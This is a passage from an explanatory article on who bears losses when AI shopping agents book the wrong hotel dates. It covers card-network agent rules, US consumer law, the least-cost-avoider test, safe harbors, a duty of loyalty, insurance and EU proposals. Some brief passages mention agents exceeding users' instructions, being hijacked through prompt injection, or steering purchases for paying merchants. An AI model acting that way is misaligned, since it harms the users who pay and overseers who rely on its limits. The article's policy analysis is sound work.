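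A signed mandate could fill that gap. Without one, Suresh writes, a disagreement between the shopper and the agent becomes "a coin flip", and issuers tend to side with the cardholder. She also expects some shoppers to claim falsely that their agent "went rogue". But she thinks merchants can often win when the shopper doesn't like what the agent bought. Worldpay serves merchants, which may influence her view of how issuers decide, but the Lisbon hotel does seem to have a strong case. Its order page showed "21 to 24 May, non-refundable", and its confirmation gave the same terms.

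Small merchants may still give up, because contesting each dispute takes staff time. Disputes also have a cost beyond the sale. In the United States and several other markets, Visa's monitoring program applies to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month if these reach 1.5% of their online Visa sales. Chargeflow gives a simplified formula for the effect of agents:

overall dispute rate = agent share × agent dispute rate + other share × other dispute rate

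A merchant might have a 0.6% dispute rate on ordinary orders. If agents place 20% of its orders and users dispute 6% of those, its overall dispute rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6%, or 1.68%. The 6% is hypothetical, and Chargeflow knows of no public figure for the actual dispute rate on orders placed by agents.

Winning a chargeback doesn't cancel the contract. If the issuer returns the $584 to the user and the booking is still binding, the hotel could sue for the money. A lawsuit over one room would rarely be worthwhile, but the hotel could refuse the user's future bookings.

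### Visa's rules for agents

Visa released its first framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. In the October edition of its rules, the requirements are in section 4.1.23. Goodwin summarizes the main duties of an agent provider, which has to register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. Chargeflow gives the individual clauses:

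| Clause | What it requires | Effect on the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.23.3 | The user's consent, an identity check and an expiry date for the instructions | Shows that the user gave instructions and that they were still in force |
| 4.1.23.4 | The agent buys only within the user's criteria | Forbids the booking if the criteria included the dates, but not if they included only the $600 limit |
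| 4.1.23.8 | An order confirmation that stays available for at least 120 days | Still available on 14 May, since 120 days from 1 March ends on 29 June |
| 4.1.23.9 | The user's consent to repeat purchases | Doesn't apply to a single booking |
| 4.1.23.10 | The cardholder is responsible for the agent provider's actions | Gives the hotel an answer to "I didn't authorize this" |
| 4.1.23.11 | Visa may disqualify an agent provider | Could protect later customers |

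Under the fourth and tenth clauses, if the user specified 14 to 17 May, the provider broke Visa's rules by letting the agent book another week. But the cardholder is still responsible for the booking "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the wording TinyFish quotes. Visa could remove the provider from its program, but none of the clauses Chargeflow lists requires the provider to repay the user.

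One argument for making the user bear the loss is that the hotel and the card issuer can't supervise an agent the user chose. Another is that users who could disown any bad purchase would have less reason to set careful limits. However, only the provider can supervise the agent's software, and this rule gives it little financial reason to do so.

Legal limits on a customer's liability still apply. Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its system, as Visa explains on its website, so they don't directly bind cardholders. A bank could copy the responsibility clause into its card agreement. But Benton notes that a bank can't use an agreement to make customers pay more than Regulation E allows, and federal law also sets the $50 limit for credit cards. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorized, Visa's clause couldn't make the user pay for it.

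Visa's clauses also set no procedure for disputes about agents, so an issuer has to use the ordinary dispute categories and decide how much weight to give the cardholder's responsibility. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, partly because banks expect calls from customers who say the agent misunderstood them.

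### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard handles them through programs such as Agent Pay. It expanded that program in September 2026 and began testing a score in the United States that estimates how likely an agent is to have started a payment. A bank could use such a score to suspect that an agent was involved even if the customer never mentions it. Mastercard's announcement doesn't cover who pays for a mistake.

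Agents also fit awkwardly into both networks' payment categories. The customer takes part in a cardholder-initiated payment. A merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription charge, is made later by the merchant and linked to an earlier payment that the customer approved. FBT Gibbons points out that when an agent picks a hotel the user has never dealt with, there is no earlier payment. The user also isn't there to take part in the new one.

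American Express is the only major card company known to promise cover for an agent's errors. It announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026. Chargeflow lists three conditions for a claim:

- the agent is registered with American Express
- the cardholder has approved the agent
- the agent sent a signed record of what the cardholder wanted to buy

The protection also covers only eligible cardholders, and further terms apply. American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it usually issues the card as well as running the network, while Visa and Mastercard would need thousands of banks to agree.

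The signed record matters most in the Lisbon case. Like a mandate, it would show the mistake only if it contained the right dates. Otherwise, the user would need other evidence, such as the original chat. An agent that typed the card number into the hotel's page without sending a signed record wouldn't meet the conditions.

The announcement doesn't specify whether American Express would pay for the agent's mistake itself or recover the money from the hotel. Suresh notes that the promise to cardholders leaves this open.

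### Payments outside the card system

Wire transfers and business payments in the United States come under state law, which gives the user much less protection. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honor the payment even if nobody authorized it. A small company whose agent wires a deposit to the wrong hotel would have little chance of recovering the money from its bank.

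Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement. The payment settles instantly, and the protocol has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but FBT Gibbons notes that they usually do so at the request of courts or law enforcement, so this is little help to a user whose hotel was booked for the wrong dates.

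### The $584 booking by four routes

For a US consumer, the table compares the wrong-week booking with a payment made by someone who has stolen the card details or token.

| How the user paid | Likely claim for the wrong week | Evidence that matters most | Who probably loses for the wrong week | Who probably loses to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Unauthorized transfer | Whether the user gave the agent access | The user | The hotel or the bank, with up to $500 from a user who reports it within 60 days |
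| Credit card | Not accepted, or not delivered as agreed | The hotel's order page, cancellation terms and confirmation | The user if the hotel contests the claim, or the hotel if it doesn't | The hotel, or the issuer if the payment passed authentication, with at most $50 from the user |
| Visa card through a registered agent | Either of the above | The user's criteria, the agent's token and the confirmation | The user, who may have a claim against the provider | Usually the issuer |
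| American Express card with agent cover | Agent error | The signed purchase record, compared with the order | American Express or the hotel | As for other credit card fraud |

A debit card user might also try a "not as described" chargeback, since the networks' categories apply to debit cards too. The hotel could answer it with the same order page.

No row lists the agent provider as likely to bear the loss, although the provider may have made the mistake. Chargeflow found no card network rule that puts chargeback costs on an agent provider. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, the company doesn't fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. A large merchant might negotiate a contract that makes the provider cover such losses, but Goodwin doubts that smaller merchants have the bargaining power.

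The result for an ordinary credit card would change if the hotel had caused the error, for example if its page displayed 14 to 17 May but its system recorded 21 to 24 May. The user could then say that the hotel hadn't delivered the room as agreed, and the best evidence would be the agent's logged image of the order page.

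## Proposals to make liability depend on the controls in place

Under current payment rules, an agent provider rarely pays for a wrong booking, even if its agent caused the mistake. Wagman wants rules that set in advance who pays, and suggests charging whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. This is the least-cost-avoider test, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

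### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

The test looks at each party that could have taken a precaution and estimates what that precaution would save:

net saving per purchase = *p* × *q* × *L* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a mistake, *q* the share of mistakes the precaution would catch, *L* the money lost and *c* the cost of the precaution. The party with the largest net saving bears the loss, which gives it a reason to take the precaution. If every party's net saving is negative, prevention isn't worth the money, and the loss should go to whoever can absorb it most easily.

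Applied to four kinds of failure, the test might come out like this:

| Failure | Cheapest precaution | Who would pay | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for "a few nights in May" and gets a bad week | Asking for the dates before booking | The agent provider | The agent asked and the user gave the wrong dates |
| The model misreads 14 to 17 May as 21 to 24 May | Comparing the order with the request | The agent provider | The hotel received a mandate with the right dates and ignored it |
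| The seller adds a hidden fee at the last step | Showing the full price from the start | The seller | An outsider planted the misleading text |
| The bank approves $640 on a payment token limited to $600 | Rejecting the payment automatically | The bank | The limit existed only in the agent's app, so the bank never received it |

The first row is the most debatable, since a user can type two dates in a few seconds. But people don't always know which details an agent needs, and the gap appears as soon as the agent has to fill in a date field. A provider also only has to write the question once for all its users.

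The test is harder to apply to prompt injection. The attacker could have prevented the loss at no cost, but may be impossible to find. The remaining candidates are the provider, which can make its agent more resistant; the website, which can filter what strangers post; and the payment company that admitted a fake merchant. Without cost figures, which nobody has published, the test doesn't clearly identify which of them should be liable.

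Some participants in a 2025 symposium suggested that regulators may be unable to produce the best behavior by shifting liability, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association (a US trade group for retail banks) and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A provider that can't reduce its model's errors any further might instead raise its prices or stop offering bookings.

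### What an approval step is worth

The figures in this example are invented, except the 13.6%, which comes from Anthropic's experiment with coding prompts. An agent books the wrong room 5% of the time, and each wrong booking loses $584. Reading an approval prompt takes the user 30 seconds, which costs $0.20 if their time is worth $24 an hour. The provider could also have ordinary software compare the dates in the order with the dates in the request.

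| Precaution | Cost per booking | Wrong bookings caught | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, attentive user | $0.20 | 50% | $14.60 |
| Prompt, inattentive user | $0.20 | 13.6% | $3.97 |
| Date comparison by the provider's software | $0.02 | 80% | $23.36 |

Every control in the table is worth its cost. The software check prevents the most loss and costs the least, so on these numbers the provider should pay for misread dates. A prompt would still be worth adding, because the software leaves 1% of bookings wrong and an attentive user who catches half of those prevents another $2.92 in losses.

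For small purchases the answer changes. A prompt pays for itself only if the possible loss exceeds:

*L* = *c* ÷ (*p* × *q*) = $0.20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $8

With the software check already running, *p* falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to $40. So a law that made providers liable whenever they failed to show a prompt would be a mistake, because providers would show prompts for toothpaste and users would read the prompt for the hotel less carefully.

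### The chip card precedent

Wagman's main precedent is the card industry's switch to chips. A thief can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copy of old data is useless. But chips help only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. In the United States, banks and shops had both put off the expense.

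Card issuers used to absorb most losses from counterfeit cards in US shops. On 1 October 2015, the major card networks changed their rules so that the loss fell on the side that had not adopted chips:

| | Shop's terminal reads chips | Shop's terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **Real card has a chip** | Card issuer pays | Merchant's side pays |
| **Real card has no chip** | Card issuer pays | Card issuer pays |

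No law required the change, and it didn't make cardholders pay in any of the four cases. Fuel stations, where replacing the pumps' card readers was expensive, eventually had their deadline extended to April 2021.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015.

Card fraud moved online, where nobody inserts a card. The Federal Reserve estimates that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total increased. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip rule doesn't explain the whole increase.

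Forkast's *The industry builds its own regulator* describes a new industry group, the Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum, that takes the migration to chip cards as its model. One weakness of the comparison is that deciding whether an agent misread a request requires judging evidence that the agent's provider usually holds, whereas the payment record includes whether a card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it.

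A rule about mandates would be the nearest equivalent for agents. The provider would pay if its agent sent no mandate, and the hotel would pay if it accepted an order that broke the mandate. Software could apply this rule as mechanically as the networks applied the chip rule. The rule would settle the Lisbon dispute if the mandate contained 14 to 17 May, but not if the agent had written the wrong week into it, because both companies would then have complied with the rule.

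Who bears the losses could also change again. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may send payments through new systems, such as stablecoins, that lack the card networks' protections. An agent could avoid a rule for registered agents by typing the card number into the hotel's page as if it were the user.

### What each side wants

At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The least-cost-avoider test gives the same result for misread dates and for Operator's egg purchase. The proposal doesn't help a user who gave a vague instruction, since an agent can hardly exceed a limit the user never set. It is one official's opinion, and no rule yet requires it.

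Providers' own terms instead make users responsible for what agents do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a suggestion that courts might use a doctrine against grossly unfair contracts to refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users. Meta has gone beyond disclaimers by publishing a white paper with an industry coalition in June, which proposes using agent verification and mandates to define an agent's authority. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), one topic at the paper's launch was how the industry could get ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention".

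Banks expect customers to call them first, whoever made the mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association considers new laws unlikely and possibly unnecessary for now. It suggests private network rules that would bind AI developers and marketplaces as well as banks and merchants. Only a small minority of participants at its symposium wanted legislation. Some participants argued that banks shouldn't be liable for incidents in which they didn't know a third party was using an agent.

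Wagman doubts that private rules can do this, because every company negotiating them would prefer another to bear the loss. The chip rule is a fair counterexample, since private networks imposed it on both banks and merchants. But banks and merchants needed the networks to issue or accept cards, and a provider whose agent fills in ordinary checkout pages needs them less.

Merchants mostly want proof that the shopper authorized the purchase. Chargeflow tells them to keep a signed consent record and their own copy of the order confirmation, and to cite Visa's rule that the cardholder is responsible for the agent. Suresh says that fraud checks designed to assess whether a shopper is trustworthy no longer work, and that merchants now need to establish authorization and intent. Neither says much about cases where a shopper authorized one purchase and got a different one.

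In an August letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged lawmakers to reject safe harbors, looser rules for experiments, and federal laws that would override state consumer protection. It argued that these shift the cost of misconduct onto the people it hurts. The public seems to share some of this concern. In a Consumer Reports (2026) survey of 4,073 US adults about AI in financial services, respondents said they think current law leaves them largely unprotected.

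Officials also disagree about new rules for AI agents. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, though he also warned companies against using them to escape blame. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

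Part of the disagreement is about whether the law has a gap. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from a foundation that runs an identity system for companies, argues that existing law can assign liability and that what is missing is proof of who authorized what. CERRE's *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, from a European think tank, in effect disagrees, arguing that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the risk among consumer, provider and trader. For a US debit card, GLEIF is probably right that existing law assigns liability, but it assigns it to the user, and better proof of the agent's mistake wouldn't change that.

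### Safe harbors for verified agents and complete logs

A safe harbor protects a party from liability if it has taken specified steps. For example, a provider might not have to pay for a wrong booking if its agent was registered, sent a signed mandate and kept a complete log. Supporters can argue that providers would know exactly what to build, and that the records would make disputes easier to settle.

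In March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to update Regulation E. According to Chargeflow, the proposal would let people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed.

Users can't judge the controls, though. Someone choosing a travel agent app can't find out whether its date check works. An approval badge is easier to understand, but a person who picked an app without one would lose money because of the company's technical choice. The chip rule avoided this by dividing the loss only between companies, not cardholders.

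Providers may also use compliance to avoid liability when the controls fail to protect the user. The Lisbon agent could have been registered, asked "Book this hotel for $584?" and logged everything, which would meet all three conditions, and the user would still have paid for the wrong week. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly argues that an off switch in addictive apps should never become "a convenient defense for manipulation". The safe harbor could instead depend on the result, protecting the provider if the order matched the user's recorded request but not merely for keeping a log.

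Small providers have a different complaint, that licensing could be slow and expensive. One symposium participant suggested that states license AI providers, as they license companies that transfer money. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's paper, money transfer licenses across 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years. Participants also raised the idea of exempting small companies from new rules, but a user loses the same $584 regardless of the provider's size.

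People who build their own agents have no outside company to claim against. Under the least-cost-avoider test, they are both user and provider, so it seems fair for them to pay for their agents' misreadings. But if a hotel were protected only when it dealt with verified agents, it would turn away unverified ones. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) describes agent identity as a clash between the internet's privacy norms and banks' need to identify people. A safe harbor that covered any order matching a signed mandate, regardless of whose agent sent it, would exclude fewer people.

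Protecting providers that keep "complete logs" is a problem because the provider seeking protection would produce the logs, and a missing entry leaves no trace. A law could instead presume that a provider without a usable log is at fault. The EU's new product liability rules do something similar when a company refuses to disclose evidence.

Another proposal from the symposium draws on US credit reporting law, which lets people dispute entries in their credit file and requires the companies involved to investigate. A user could ask to see the data behind an agent's choice, and regulators could use the same data to look for conflicts of interest. The paper lists drawbacks, including slow procedures, trade secrets and the cost of answering disputes. A slow procedure may still be better than none for a user who has already paid for a non-refundable hotel room.

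The symposium also discussed a certification scheme for agents, modeled on the security standards that card companies impose on payment processors. An uncertified agent would face restrictions or a ban. An industry body can update its standards faster than a legislature can change a law, but the companies that write the standards may favor themselves.

### A duty of loyalty

None of these controls would have revealed why an agent chose a $584 room over an equally good one at $510. A duty of loyalty would require the agent's provider to put the user's interests first, or at least to disclose when something else influenced the choice.

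Human agents already have a duty to disclose conflicts of interest. In the Consumer Bankers Association's example, a real estate agent who helps someone buy a home must tell the buyer if another party is paying them. In most states, the agent can then continue only if the buyer consents. Participants at the symposium debated whether AI tools count as agents in this legal sense, which remains unclear. If they don't, they may not have this duty, but participants thought a provider that hid such a conflict might still be breaking existing law against deceptive practices.

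Wagman wants enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves and how a provider discloses paid influence, plus independent checks. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change.

A stricter option is to ban merchants from paying providers to steer their agents' purchases. One proposal at the symposium would copy the US ban on kickbacks for referrals in many mortgage-related services. As the paper describes it, the ban would apply when a merchant pays a provider to make its agent buy only from that merchant. A provider could still accept payment to rank a hotel first, as long as it left the other hotels on the list, and position alone has a large effect on what agents pick.

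People may click past disclosures. A ban on all commissions would be more effective, but some agents that are now free might then start charging users. Neither measure would help with errors unrelated to loyalty, such as an agent misreading a calendar.

### Insurance

Wagman argues that once the rules assign a risk to someone, companies can price and insure it. In the invented example above, the expected loss is $29.20 per booking with no controls and $2.92 with the software check and an attentive user. An insurer that could verify those controls would charge a provider far less for having them, so the provider would save money by adding them even if no law required it.

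The user would also get paid sooner, because an insurer could refund the $584 and then dispute liability with the provider or the hotel, as car insurers do. American Express's cover for agent errors works somewhat like this for its cardholders.

Insurers would struggle to set a price because there are no good public figures on how often agents' mistakes cost people money. Many mistakes can also happen at once. If a faulty update caused 2,000 wrong bookings in one day at $584 each, the insurer would owe $1,168,000. Some users would also write less careful instructions if they knew somebody else would pay, so a policy might need a small excess, such as the first $25 of each loss.

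Licensing could include a simpler safeguard, the surety bond, which a provider would buy from an insurer or similar company. That company would pay customers if the provider failed to pay what it owed them. This matters most with small providers, because customers may recover little from a bankrupt company even if their claim is valid.

### What governments and networks have adopted

According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK is written for purchases by AI agents. The card networks have moved faster than lawmakers, but mostly on identity and consent.

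| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who pays when an agent makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's rules for agent providers | In force | The cardholder answers for the agent, though Visa can remove the provider |
| American Express's agent cover | Announced in April | American Express covers eligible cardholders, on conditions |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay Trust Framework | Launched in September | Not addressed |
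| Draft framework from EMVCo, the networks' standards body | Comments closed in September | Not addressed |
| UK Treasury review of payment rules | Consultation closed in October | Undecided |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November | Left largely to national law |

American Express comes closest to making liability depend on controls, since it rules out a claim if the agent is unregistered or a record is missing. Visa's rules leave the cardholder responsible when an agent misreads a date, which is roughly the reverse of what the least-cost-avoider test recommends. For fraud, however, the networks already shift losses to the card issuer when a registered agent pays with a network token.

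The European proposal has the most detailed rules. Article 26 would require providers to offer three settings when someone first uses an agent: the user confirms every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none. Users could change the setting at any time and would keep their consumer rights under all three. If a merchant pays the provider for proposing a contract, the provider would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had chosen to confirm none.

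According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), breaking these rules would count as an unfair practice in itself, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

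In the Lisbon case, a user who chose to confirm every contract would have to be shown the key terms, which for a hotel should include the dates, before the agent booked. A user who asked to confirm only bookings above $600 would not be shown these terms, because the room cost $584. The commission on the more expensive room would trigger a disclosure whichever setting the user chose.
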